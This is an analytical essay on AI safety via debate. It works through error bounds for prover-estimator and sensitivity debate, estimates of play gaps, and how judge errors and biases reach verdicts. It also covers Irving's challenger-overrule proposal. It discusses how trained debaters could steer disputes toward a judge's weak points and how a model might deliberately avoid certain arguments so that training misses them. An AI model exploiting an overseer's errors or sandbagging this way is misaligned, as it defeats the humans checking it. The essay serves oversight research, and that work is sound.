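The earlier preprint required α to be below τ/2n for an error rate under 4τ. At depth 1 with τ = 0.01, its settings gave n = 640,000 and a limit on α of about 7.8 × 10⁻⁹. The corrected theorem allows a much larger α when the argument is stable, but its limit can be even stricter than the old one when the argument is unstable. For example, suppose Alice splits a computation of about a million steps in half twenty times, and every step must be right. Each split has ρ = 2, since an error in either half spoils the whole. K is then 2^21, or about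 two million, and α has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁹.

The limit on γ matters as much as the limit on α. At depth 3 with ρ = 4 and τ = 0.01, provability and stability may each fail on at most one question in 25,600. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Beth Barnes, who first described the obfuscated arguments problem, commented on their post that it seemed easy to find things that debaters know but can't support with a compact and stable argument, although such cases might be rare. If they make up 1% of the questions, the term 2γK exceeds 5 and the theorem certifies nothing.

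The calculation assumes that Alice argues as usual on the bad questions and may lose heavily. As a partial remedy, which the paper doesn't discuss, she can always declare every estimate about right. She then keeps any opening payment and risks nothing, so her payoff can't fall below zero. To use this remedy, she must recognise the questions on which she lacks a good argument, which the theorem doesn't require of her. If she can, the extra term shrinks from about 2γK to 2γ, which adds only two percentage points when γ is 1%.

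### Sampling subclaims by their sensitivity

Li and colleagues don't use Bob's probabilities. In fractional block sensitivity debate, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and answers each one. She loses immediately if her answers don't combine into the answer she is defending. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers, and she loses if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds taken from the same calculation. This repeats for d levels until the judge answers a leaf question, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

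A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, making the total as small as possible while keeping the weight of every sensitive block at least 1. This minimum total is the fractional block sensitivity, which is at most ρ. Bob then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their total weight is therefore at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

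Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support the assumption. At least 17 of the 66 must change to reverse the majority, so Bob gives each of them a weight of 1/17, and the weights sum to a sensitivity of 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues use fractions of the literature instead of whole papers and get exactly 4. If the majority is really against the assumption, Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and checking one at random exposes her about a quarter of the time. If every step has to be true for the conclusion to hold, the sensitivity equals the number of steps, and Bob can do no better than picking a step at random.

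Over d levels, a wrong answer loses with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is one debate in 64. An honest Alice who can find an argument tree within the limit, and can answer the questions in it, always wins. The cost of a wrong answer is therefore at least ρ^(−d) in win probability, and it follows that

e ≤ αρ^d

if Bob samples exactly as the protocol prescribes. Li and colleagues prove the chance of losing, and the conversion is arithmetic on their theorem. With α = 0.001 it gives 6.4%. This bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, since an Alice who is wrong on 6.4% of questions and loses one in 64 of those debates gives up exactly 0.001. If Bob may also fall short of his best play by α, the limit doubles to 12.8%.

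Bob's gap may be easier to remove in this protocol because he only needs to know how the conclusion depends on Alice's answers, not which of them are wrong. If the rule for combining answers is explicit and the weights are easy to compute, a developer could write Bob's side as an ordinary program. That is much harder when the debaters argue in prose and nobody has specified the rule exactly.

Repeating the debate and requiring Alice to win every run makes a wrong answer more likely to be caught. At depth 3, 293 runs catch one with 99% probability. Rewarding her only for winning all of them would raise c from 1/64 to 0.99, so e could hardly exceed α. But α would then be her play gap in a harder game. If Alice is honest but loses one run in a thousand by mistake, she fails to win all 293 about 25% of the time. Her play gap is then about 0.25, which makes the new bound worse than the original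 6.4%. Repetition helps most when honest mistakes are much rarer than one in 293 runs.

A cleverer protocol that can only question the judge couldn't avoid the factor ρ^d altogether. Where its conditions hold, Li and colleagues' lower bound also limits how much any protocol can penalize a wrong answer. If the checker asks m questions, the chance of accepting an argument that becomes wrong under a second oracle may fall by only m/ρ^d. To be right 99% of the time under either oracle, a checker must therefore ask at least 0.98ρ^d questions, or 63 in the example. Simply repeating the debate takes 293.

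The table gives the largest play gap at which each guarantee still certifies an error rate of about 5%, with ρ = 4. For prover-estimator debate, it uses τ = 0.01, which leaves part of the 5% for η and for failed conditions. For sensitivity debate, it allows both debaters to fall short by α and assumes that every question has a suitable argument tree.

| Depth | Play gap, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (payoff from −1 to 1) | Play gap, Li and colleagues (win probability) | Runs that catch a wrong answer with 99% probability, Li and colleagues |
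|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000625 | 0.00625 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.000039 | 0.00039 | 293 |
| 6 | 0.0000006 | 0.000006 | about 18,900 |

### One question or the average question

A system with a 5% error rate over a distribution of questions can still be wrong about everything that matters. If 5% of a coding assistant's training questions concern security, the assistant could be wrong on every one of them and right on all the rest. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate allows this, because Bob's good strategy limits Alice's payoff only on average. The guarantee also doesn't transfer to a new mix of questions. If users ask this assistant about security half the time, its error rate becomes 50%.

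With sensitivity debate, someone who doubts an answer can rerun the debate on that question as many times as their resources allow. If Alice's play gap on a single question is below ρ^(−d), her answer to it must be right. But training measures rewards averaged over many questions, and an average gap of 0.001 can include large gaps on a few of them. So the bound e ≤ αρ^d applies only to the average over questions, even in a protocol whose theorem covers every question. The worst-case theorem becomes useful when somebody reruns the debate. Even then, a loss for Alice doesn't prove that her answer was false, since she may have had a true answer but no argument for it within the sensitivity limit.

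The kind of equilibrium also affects what Bob has to learn. In prover-estimator debate, his good strategy depends on Alice's, so it changes with every update to her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns only from debates in which he has nearly adapted to her current strategy. In sensitivity debate, the honest strategy is dominant, and Bob's sampling rule is the same whatever Alice does. A developer can therefore check whether he follows the rule without assessing how well it suits Alice's current strategy.

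### Estimating the play gap

All these conversions require an upper bound on α, which nobody observes directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest reading the success of training from the prover's average payoff. Call it v. By the soundness bound, v is at most (1 − e)/K + η + α, where α is now Bob's play gap alone. Rearranging gives

e ≤ 1 − K(v − η − α).

This version is attractive because it doesn't involve Alice's play gap or assume that her arguments are stable or that she knows the answers. With K = 256, the highest payoff she can get from a perfect Bob is about 0.0039. If she averages 0.0038 and both η and α are negligible, the error rate is at most 2.7%. But if Bob's play gap is 0.001, the limit rises to 28%, because a high payoff for Alice may just mean that Bob is playing badly. If she averages more than 1/K + η, Bob's play gap is at least the excess.

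The measurement must also be very precise. Distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 5% requires detecting a difference of 0.04/256, or about 0.00016, in the average payoff. If individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the developer needs about 400,000 debates to reduce the standard error to the size of that difference.

In sensitivity debate, the conversion is simpler if a program plays Bob's part exactly, because Alice's error rate is then at most ρ^d times the share of debates she loses. Suppose she wins 10,000 debates in a row on independently chosen questions at depth 3. With 95% confidence, she loses fewer than three in 10,000, so her error rate is below about 1.9%. This calculation requires 10,000 answers from the judge but no estimate of how well Alice could have played.

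If Bob is a trained model, a developer can look for his play gap by freezing Alice and training a new Bob against her for longer. If her payoff drops by 0.01, the old Bob had a play gap of at least 0.01. If it doesn't drop, the old Bob may already have been excellent, or the new one may have missed the same opportunity. The experiment therefore gives only a lower bound on α, but the error calculation needs an upper bound.

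In sensitivity debate, the developer can test Alice against a frozen Bob, but this doesn't work for a Stackelberg equilibrium. Her play gap there compares her current payoff with what another strategy would earn after Bob had adapted to it. A new Alice might beat the frozen Bob by exploiting a weakness that he would soon correct. The developer therefore has to retrain Bob against each new Alice, which takes more compute, and Bob's own play gap remains a source of error.

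A failed search establishes an upper bound only if there is an exploration guarantee, which is an argument that training would have found a better strategy if one had been within the model's reach. For a small game, exhaustive search provides this guarantee. Nobody can list all the strategies for debates in ordinary language, so the argument would have to rest on indirect evidence, such as longer training, different starting points and hints about known flaws all failing to improve play. Even this evidence would be unreliable if the model deliberately avoided trying certain arguments, because its retrained copies might avoid them too.

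A play gap can also widen again after someone has measured it. Irving and colleagues (2018) describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one returns to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents this. They knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably on optimal play, but were hopeful because it had succeeded in games like Go.

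### Training small models as prover and estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play a version of prover-estimator debate. The prover defended a particular answer to a multiple-choice question about a long passage from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Both debaters started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 served as the oracle, and a majority vote over repeated checks decided each leaf. The estimator trained after every round of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the oracle's answers, while the prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth round. This let the estimator, as follower, adapt faster than the prover, as leader, much as the theory recommends.

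Neither debater learned much over as many as 100 rounds. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear upward trend, and the errors in its probabilities stayed noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. It behaved almost the same as the starting model, and Guan and Hou remark that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. They also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, but the estimator's errors still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

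In their abstract, Guan and Hou report that the agents converged to degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapsed into uninformative equilibria. Their measurements don't support that description very well. The prover barely changed, so it didn't converge to anything, and nothing in its reward suggests that it was exploiting the estimator. In the published protocol, a prover can avoid negative payoffs by declaring that every estimate is about right, so an average below zero would prove a play gap. Guan and Hou calculated rewards somewhat differently, so the comparison is only approximate, but their prover looks like a weak player far from any equilibrium.

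They argue that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. But the limitations they list include small models, little computing power, shallow debates and no direct training in how to split a claim, and any of these might explain it. They also trained the estimator to match the oracle rather than to minimise the prover's reward, so the game wasn't the zero-sum one in the theorem. The study is decent evidence that the right incentives don't by themselves produce competent play, but weak evidence about what much larger models would do, and it didn't test obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou propose training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, then freezing it before the prover starts learning. A fixed estimator would at least show whether the prover can learn to play against any opponent at all.

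## Tracing how a judge's errors reach the verdict

Suppose now that the debaters play perfectly, so α = 0, but the judge sometimes gives a wrong answer to a small question at a leaf. Whether the error changes the verdict depends largely on whether the judge would repeat it and whether a debater can steer the debate towards it.

### Errors that repetition removes

A careful but tired reviewer might misread one study in five. If these errors are random, meaning each misreading is independent of the others, asking more reviewers helps, because a majority of 15 such reviewers is wrong only about 0.4% of the time.

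Suppose instead that 60% of reviewers would trust a library's official documentation even though production runs a different version. A single reviewer is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of 15 is wrong 79% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. This error is systematic, meaning it comes from something the reviewers have in common, so adding reviewers makes the wrong verdict more likely.

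*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) models human judgement as a random process in which a randomly chosen person answers the question. Each reply is independent, so repeated asking gives a more precise estimate of the share of people who would say yes, but it can't show whether they are right. If three-quarters of raters say a study has a serious flaw, the other quarter may be careless, or they may be the only ones who know the statistical method. The model represents both cases by the same probability, 0.75. The paper suggests that future work could separate inherent randomness from a judge's lack of knowledge.

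*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes some panels of AI judges that were deliberately given shared errors. All the judges on these panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The experimenters wrote a true or a false general belief into each judge's instructions, and in half the panels the misinformed judges outnumbered the others by one. After reading a debate, panels of three were right 53.8% of the time by majority vote and panels of seven 56.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Because half the panels had a misinformed majority, voting could hardly do much better unless the debate corrected some of the judges. But when Claude Sonnet 4 judged alone with a false belief, it picked the right answer 13.1% of the time before a debate and only 8.1% after it. Most of the other commercial models became more accurate after a debate, and Gemini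 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The experiment illustrates what voting does to a shared error, but it can't show how common such errors are, because the experimenters introduced them.

The paper reports its largest gains for human judges when they voted as a group, but these gains compare votes before and after the debate, so they mostly measure the effect of the debate, not of voting. After the debate, group votes were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individual judges in the same conditions. If three judges were each right 61.3% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 67% of the time. The samples are too small to tell whether shared errors explain the shortfall.

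### Small errors on every question

Even a judge without large errors may be slightly off on every question, and a long argument could add these errors up. The 2024 paper has a protocol and a condition for this case. Its example is a plan, M, for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. M instructs a researcher to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement, so M puts that question to the oracle. The debate then goes as follows:

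1. Alice carries out M one step at a time. Wherever M calls for a judgement, she states the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes.
2. Each debater contributes a random number, and the two together turn Alice's probability into a definite yes or no for later steps to use. The draw is fair as long as one debater's number is random.
3. Bob may stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. People then answer that one question many times. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure, and otherwise she loses.
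4. If Bob never objects, the result of M's last step is the verdict.

If Alice says that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in a certain study, and Bob objects, raters look only at that study. The paper calls this debate doubly efficient because the honest debater needs little more computing time than it takes to carry out M, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of M. But Alice has to write out the whole argument.

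Bob can't prove Alice wrong when her figure is only slightly off, and thousands of such discrepancies could produce a different verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to be K-Lipschitz at O. This means that for any other oracle O′ and every question x,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × the largest difference between O and O′ on any small question,

where the difference on a small question is the gap between their probabilities of saying yes. If no probability shifts by more than δ, the outcome shifts by at most Kδ. (Here δ is an error on a small question, whereas earlier it was an error in the score of a whole action.)

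The paper introduces the condition to deal with estimation errors, but it also applies if O is an accurate judge and O′ is the actual one. If K = 10 and δ = 0.01, the probability that M outputs yes can change by at most 0.1. The paper counts yes as the right answer if M outputs it with a probability above 2/3, so with the actual judge that probability is still above 0.567. Using this figure in the paper's proof gives an honest Alice at least a 53.8% chance of winning, compared with 63.4% when the judge is accurate. She is still more likely to win than lose, and repeated debates would show this. With δ = 0.02, the lower bound on the probability of yes falls from 0.567 to 0.467, which no longer establishes which answer is more likely.

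K depends on how M uses the answers. Suppose M asks 100 people a yes-or-no question, and each answer has a 1% chance of being reversed. If M reports the answer of one person picked at random, its result has only a 1% chance of changing, so K can be as low as 1. If M reports whether the number of yeses is odd, a single reversal makes the result wrong. M is right only 56.6% of the time in this case, so K must be more than 43. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also contrast a mean with a parity, and remark that it is almost meaningless to ask people for a statistic as delicate as a parity. In the worst case K grows in proportion to the number of steps in M, so a low K is a substantial assumption about a long plan.

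The protection also requires many answers. To settle one dispute, the published protocol collects 192d² log 100 of them, where d = 150K, which is about two billion for K = 10. A tighter proof might lower that number, but the protocol still has to detect a discrepancy of 1/(4d), or 1/6,000 for K = 10. When opinion is evenly divided, just reducing the standard error to that size takes nine million answers.

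### A judge who is flatly wrong about a few questions

The Lipschitz condition uses the judge's largest error on any question, so a judge who is perfect on a million questions and certain to be wrong on one more has δ = 1. With K = 10, the bound then allows the outcome to shift by 10. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out, even if K is only 1.

The bound doesn't imply that the verdict will be wrong either. M may never ask the one question the oracle gets wrong, or the answer may have little effect on the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could cope with an oracle that errs on a limited set of questions, chosen either by an adversary or at random. Working out how such an oracle affects a verdict requires looking at which questions the debaters bring to it.

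### Choosing the leaf

Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 leaves to be true, and they are all true. The judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves of this kind, at random places. Somebody who put one randomly chosen leaf to the judge would get a wrong answer 1% of the time. But Bob chooses the leaf, and a single one that the judge will reject is enough for him. The chance that the argument contains at least one is

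1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

If Bob can always find such a leaf when one exists, a judge who is 99% accurate rejects a correct claim 63% of the time.

This requires the judge to err on the same questions every time. If the judge instead erred at random 1% of the time, no leaf would be a better target than any other, and Bob would win only 1% of the time. The 63% figure also assumes that errors on different leaves are independent. If the errors were all in one argument out of a hundred, Bob would have none to exploit in the other 99.

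Bob also has to find the leaf. This is easier when the judge's errors are systematic, because a debater who wins once by citing outdated documentation can learn to do it again. Errors without a pattern would be hard to predict, even for a debater who knew the judge well.

The error must also favour the debater who finds it. A leaf that the judge wrongly accepts is useless to Bob, but it could help Alice defend a false claim. If her argument has one false leaf, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of false leaves, the argument passes 1% of the time. If she can choose among 100 arguments, each with a different false leaf, the chance that at least one will pass is again 63%. An honest Alice can also choose among arguments. If she has five separate ways to support a true claim, each with 100 leaves, the chance that the judge would accept every leaf of at least one is about 90%. But if the same prejudice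 affects all five arguments, switching between them would not help her.

Debaters may also be able to cause errors in the judge's reasoning, rather than only exploit existing ones. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. Rewriting one side's speeches, for instance to make them longer or add jargon, shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models towards the rewritten side and none the other way. The figure therefore overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, but training would select for persuasive rhetoric in much the same way. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches in each debate, so they didn't test whether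 the effect would cancel out if both sides used such rhetoric.

A majority vote over the same 100 leaves is much more robust. If Alice knows that the judge will reject one of them, she can concede it and still have 99, whereas she can't concede any when every leaf has to be true. To reverse the vote, the judge would have to reject 50 true leaves when the expected number is one, and the chance of that is below one in 10^70. A narrow majority gives far less protection. If only 51 leaves are true and the judge makes no mistakes about the others, one wrongly rejected leaf reverses the vote, and the chance of at least one is 40%.

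These figures again depend on the errors being scattered. A judge who wrongly distrusts one statistical method could reject enough papers at once to overturn a two-thirds majority. The proof of Li and colleagues' lower bound shows that the conclusion can always be reversed by misjudging some set of leaves whose share of the total is no larger than one divided by the whole argument's sensitivity. That share gets smaller as the argument gets deeper. Reversing a two-thirds majority requires changing a sixth of the votes. In a tree with three levels of such votes, changing a sixth of a sixth of a sixth of the leaves, or about one in 216, can be enough. A judge who is right about 99.5% of the leaves could still reverse the conclusion if the errors fell in the worst places.

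### Natural and induced questions

How often errors fall in bad places depends on the questions the judge gets. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, which is the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, which is the questions that reach the judge at the leaves once the debaters have learned to play well. He expects the two to be very different, because trained debaters may concentrate on strange questions that hardly ever arise otherwise.

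Suppose a code reviewer is wrong about every question that depends on an outdated manual and right about everything else. If such questions make up 1% of ordinary review work, an evaluator who samples that work will find β = 1%. But if trained debaters narrow the dispute to such a question in 40% of debates, the reviewer will be wrong in 40% of them, because the mix of questions has changed even though the reviewer's judgement has not.

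By elementary probability, if no question comes up more than w times as often in debates as it does naturally, the judge's error rate in debates is at most wβ. In the example, w is 40. With β = 1%, the limit becomes useless once w reaches 100. We have no general reason to expect w to be small, since debaters are rewarded for finding the questions that decide a dispute. A low average error offers little protection against a search that finds the exceptions, as with the single overrated action among a hundred.

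Debaters also search for questions that the judge will answer correctly, which is how debate is supposed to work. In the pull request dispute, the reviewer steered towards a version number because anyone could look it up. The induced error rate can therefore be lower than the natural one. The induced rate rises when a judge's error would let an otherwise losing debater win and that debater has enough control over the argument to reach the error.

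Developers may not know the natural distribution, but they can observe the induced one by recording the leaf questions that trained debaters produce. But the induced distribution shifts whenever the debaters learn something new, so a judge who did well on last month's leaf questions may do badly on this month's, especially if the debaters have since learned where the judge is weak.

### Feature debates

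*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) introduces feature debates, a model for calculating how far a perfectly played debate ends up from the truth. The world, w, is an infinite list of numbers called features. The question asks for f(w), a function of those features with values from 0 to 1. Both debaters know the whole list. Each states an answer, a₁ or a₂, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The model assumes that debaters don't lie about features, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it.

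The judge starts with correct probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them correctly on each revealed feature to reach a final estimate, f̂. If the debaters' answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater's reward is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁| and the second's is the negative of that, so each tries to give an answer closer to f̂ than the opponent's. The answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome. The order of speaking is random.

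The debate error is |f(w) − a|, where a is the outcome. Unlike L(x) in the equilibrium theorems, f(w) doesn't depend on the judge, so this error measures how far the outcome is from the truth.

One of their cases shows how perfect play can mislead. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose a pull request is sound only if ten functions all work. Let f be 1 if they all work and 0 otherwise. In fact they all work. The judge gives each function an independent 50% chance of working, and each debater has time to reveal four features. One debater reveals four working functions, and the other reveals four features unrelated to the functions. Six functions remain unexamined, so the judge's final estimate is (1/2)^6, or 1/64. Perfect players foresee this, so both answer 1/64 at the start. The true answer is 1, so the debate error is about 0.98, although neither debater has said anything false.

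The judge's mistake is to treat the features as if nobody had selected them. The second debater knew which of the ten functions, if any, were broken, and could have won outright by showing a broken one if there had been one. A judge who took this into account would conclude that none was broken. The same kind of inference makes one well-played game of Go informative about the opening. The judge in the model doesn't make this inference, so repeating the debate with a thousand copies of that judge would leave the answer at 1/64.

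Kovařík and Carey identify three conditions under which the debate error is small:

- The answer depends on no more than N features. Either debater can then reveal all of them without help, and the error is zero. In the example, ten turns each would be enough.
- The later features matter less and less. Suppose each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and the first feature can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, and so on. The error is then at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L = 1 and 25 turns each, that is about 0.03.
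- The features are independent pieces of evidence, and what the debaters leave out is weak or evenly balanced. Each piece then adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the judge's odds, and each debater presents its strongest pieces first.

The verdict can depend heavily on which side the omitted evidence favors. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. One side has two arguments that each move the log-odds by 2 in its favor, and the other has six that each move them by 1 in the opposite direction. With six turns each, the judge hears all the evidence and ends with log-odds of 4 − 6 = −2, or a 12% probability that the first side is right. With two turns each, the judge hears only two arguments from each side and ends with log-odds of 4 − 2 = +2, or 88%.

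According to the paper, a debate is probably far from the truth if a debater's reward changes a lot when the speaking order is reversed. This test is worth running because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. But it would miss the failure with the ten functions, where the judge ends at 1/64 whoever speaks first.

### Errors that all point the same way

Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities, and they leave the analysis to later work. Suppose the judges of proposed AI safety schemes are too optimistic, as Irving fears, and start with odds of success that are three times too high. If the evidence is independent and they weigh every argument correctly, each argument multiplies the odds by the right factor, so the final odds are also three times too high, however long the debate lasts. The judges would give a scheme with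 a true 50% chance of working a 75% chance.

If the developer adopts every scheme the judges rate at 60% or more, it will adopt schemes with a true chance as low as one in three, but it will never reject a scheme that really reaches 60%. All its mistakes are wrong adoptions, so they accumulate as it holds more debates.

A judge who is nearly always right can produce the same pattern when debaters choose the leaf. In the example where all 100 leaves must be true, suppose the judge errs only by rejecting 1% of true leaves. Correct claims then lose 63% of the time, and false claims never win. If the judge erred only by accepting false leaves, every wrong verdict would be a win for a false claim.

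None of this contradicts a theorem about equilibrium, because the theorem's standard of correctness includes the judge's replies. By that standard, the 75% rating and the rejected claim are both correct. The play gap is zero, and a second debate in front of the same judge gives the same result. Imperfect debaters would sometimes miss the leaf that wins for them, so the verdicts would vary a little. Better training removes that variation, and the verdicts then follow the judge's bias more closely.

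## Choosing a protocol that tolerates some judge errors

The proofs about debate hold for any judge, so a guarantee about the truth requires an additional assumption about the judge's errors and a protocol that uses it. The proposals so far assume that errors are rare, that they are independent, or that each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim.

### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

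In 2025 Irving proposed a rule for a judge who is wrong about a small share of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks every possible question as accepted or rejected. If the judge then has to answer a rejected question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with his own. He may reject at most a share β of all questions, weighted by how common each one is under a distribution μ.

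If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win at equilibrium if and only if some argument for her statement withstands errors on a share β of questions. The post gives no proof, but this condition does bring the guarantee closer to the truth. If the judge is wrong on at most a share β of questions, Bob could reject exactly those questions and substitute the true answers. An argument that survives everything Bob can do also survives this, so the checking procedure M would accept it with all the judge's mistakes corrected. This does not show that M's instructions are good.

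Suppose the judge in the pull request dispute treats official documentation as proof of how a library behaves. If such questions make up 1% of μ and β is 1%, Bob can reject the judge's answers to all of them. Alice then needs other evidence that the function works, such as a test run in the production environment.

Bob can also use his allowance to overturn correct answers. If a true claim needs all 100 of its leaves, he can defeat it by rejecting one. So a loss for Alice doesn't establish the opposite claim, and if she would lose defending either side, the debate doesn't settle the question.

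The choice of μ determines how much judge error an argument can withstand. Suppose μ gives equal weight to the leaves of a single argument tree with three levels of two-thirds votes. Bob has to overturn about one leaf in 216, or 0.46%, to defeat the claim, so it survives when β is 0.4% and can fail when β is 0.5%. Suppose instead that μ covers a million equally common questions from ordinary code review, and the argument uses 1,000 of them. With β at 0.4%, Bob may reject 4,000 questions, including all 1,000 that the argument uses.

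*How to Avoid Debate* uses a similar condition for a different purpose. According to Li and colleagues, one of its single-prover protocols requires a computation whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change, which lets a verifier check the computation by sampling. They also show that if the result stays the same when a share β of the answers change, the computation's sensitivity is at most about 1/β. For the two-thirds vote this gives 6, while the weights Bob calculates in their own protocol give 4. The same condition offers some protection against a mistaken judge, because if the judge errs on less than that share of the questions in the computation, correcting the errors wouldn't change the result.

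### A saved copy of the challenger

Bob can't write his classifier down, because it has to cover every question anyone might put to the judge. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the classifier:

1. The debaters receive the question, and the developer saves a copy of Bob before the debate begins.
2. To find out whether Bob rejects a small question, the developer asks Cliff, then resets him so that he remembers nothing between questions.
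3. The developer draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate as usual, except that Bob may set the answer to any question Cliff rejects.

The third step takes little effort because the sampled questions go to a model rather than a person. With 3,000 samples, a copy that rejects 1% of questions will reject about 30, and one that rejects 2% will reject about 60, so a developer can usually tell them apart. The order of the steps also helps Alice because she can predict which questions Cliff will reject and choose an argument that avoids them, if she has one.

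One problem is that Cliff has to work out his objections before he hears any of the argument. Irving considers building Cliff up gradually as the debate descends the tree, but the same question for the judge may come up in different branches, and Irving doesn't know how to divide the allowance between them. Limited computing power is also a problem, because Bob can then use only sets of errors that have a compact description, such as "reject whatever rests on official documentation", and not a list of thousands of unrelated misreadings. This may be tolerable, since systematic errors follow a pattern, but Bob still has to discover the pattern. Irving's intuition is that something meaningful can be proved for debaters with limited computing power, though he isn't confident.

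### Dai's objections

Wei Dai's objection that many questions have no true answers to check the judge against also applies to choosing β. Besides comparing the judge with better-resourced teams, which requires knowing μ, Irving suggested raising β until the system stops making progress on its task, such as AI safety research, and then lowering it a little. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing", but expected developers to set many safety parameters this way.

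This procedure measures how many judge errors the work can tolerate, but it doesn't measure how many the judge makes. If the system stays useful up to β = 0.4% and the judge is wrong on 2% of questions, false claims may still survive. The developer would have to state that the guarantee holds if the judge errs on at most 0.4% of μ.

Even a correct measurement of β might not stay correct. Roger Dearnaley pointed out in the same discussion that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. Under the rule, whether the judge errs depends only on the question, but if a debater can flatter or confuse the judge, the share of wrong answers also depends on how the debater behaves.

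Dai's other objection was that Bob could reject just the few answers that matter. His analogy replaces the human with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell correctly whether a program eventually stops, which no algorithm can do. The debate is about whether one program T stops, and μ gives every program equal weight. The answers relevant to T are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can reject them all without exceeding his allowance. Alice then seems to lose unless she can prove the result herself, even though the oracle is never wrong.

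Dai asked whether Bob chooses the classifier after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff he does, since the copy is made after Bob has seen it. Irving replied about β but not about the analogy, and the objection seems right for any μ that spreads its weight widely. If Bob had to choose a single classifier before seeing the question, he couldn't aim at T. But he would then choose the classifier that won him the most debates overall, which might not contain the judge's actual mistakes, so some false claims could get through. Concentrating μ on questions from the debate itself also limits Bob's power, but the developer then has to assume that the judge is accurate on questions that trained debaters have selected.

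### Replacing one judgement with several

Another approach is to outvote the judge's errors. In section 8 of their 2025 preprint on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues for the first time distinguish the human oracle O from a true oracle O\*. They treat O as a random draw from a distribution of possible judges, each a noisy approximation of O\*. The right answer L(x) depends on O\*, so a theorem about L is no longer relative to the judge.

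A condition called s-support connects the two oracles. For every question u that M would put to O\*, there must be s other questions whose answers are evidence about u. The human's answer to each must match O\*(u) with probability at least 1 − ε/4n, where ε is the stability parameter and n is the length of the original question. This must hold whatever the human answers to the others. For example, even if fourteen of the answers are wrong, the chance that a fifteenth is wrong must still be at most ε/4n.

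For ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the permitted error rate is 2.5 in a million, which is lower than a person could be expected to achieve. According to the paper, an accuracy of two-thirds is also enough if there is more evidence to vote on. A majority vote over about 220 independent judgements at that accuracy reaches an error rate of 2.5 in a million, by a standard bound on majority votes.

Theorem 8.3 then replaces each question to O\* with a majority vote over the human's answers to the s supporting questions. If s is large enough, the new procedure gives the same answer as the original, except with probability at most ε/4n. It also has a stable decomposition, so an honest Alice can defend it. The preprint uses a definition of stability that the authors have since replaced, but the proof that the votes recover the true answers doesn't rely on that definition.

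The proof adapts John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. It takes a vote at every level of the argument as well as at the leaves, and each copy of a subargument needs fresh evidence so that its errors are independent of the other copies' errors. With κ copies at each of d levels, every original question needs κ^d pieces of evidence. The paper leaves κ general, but 15 copies and three levels would require 3,375 pieces. Voting also multiplies the number of subclaims in each split, q, by κ. The preprint's upper bound on the size of Bob's strategy contains the factor 2^(2q), so using 15 copies to turn 2 subclaims into 30 raises that factor from 16 to about 10^18.

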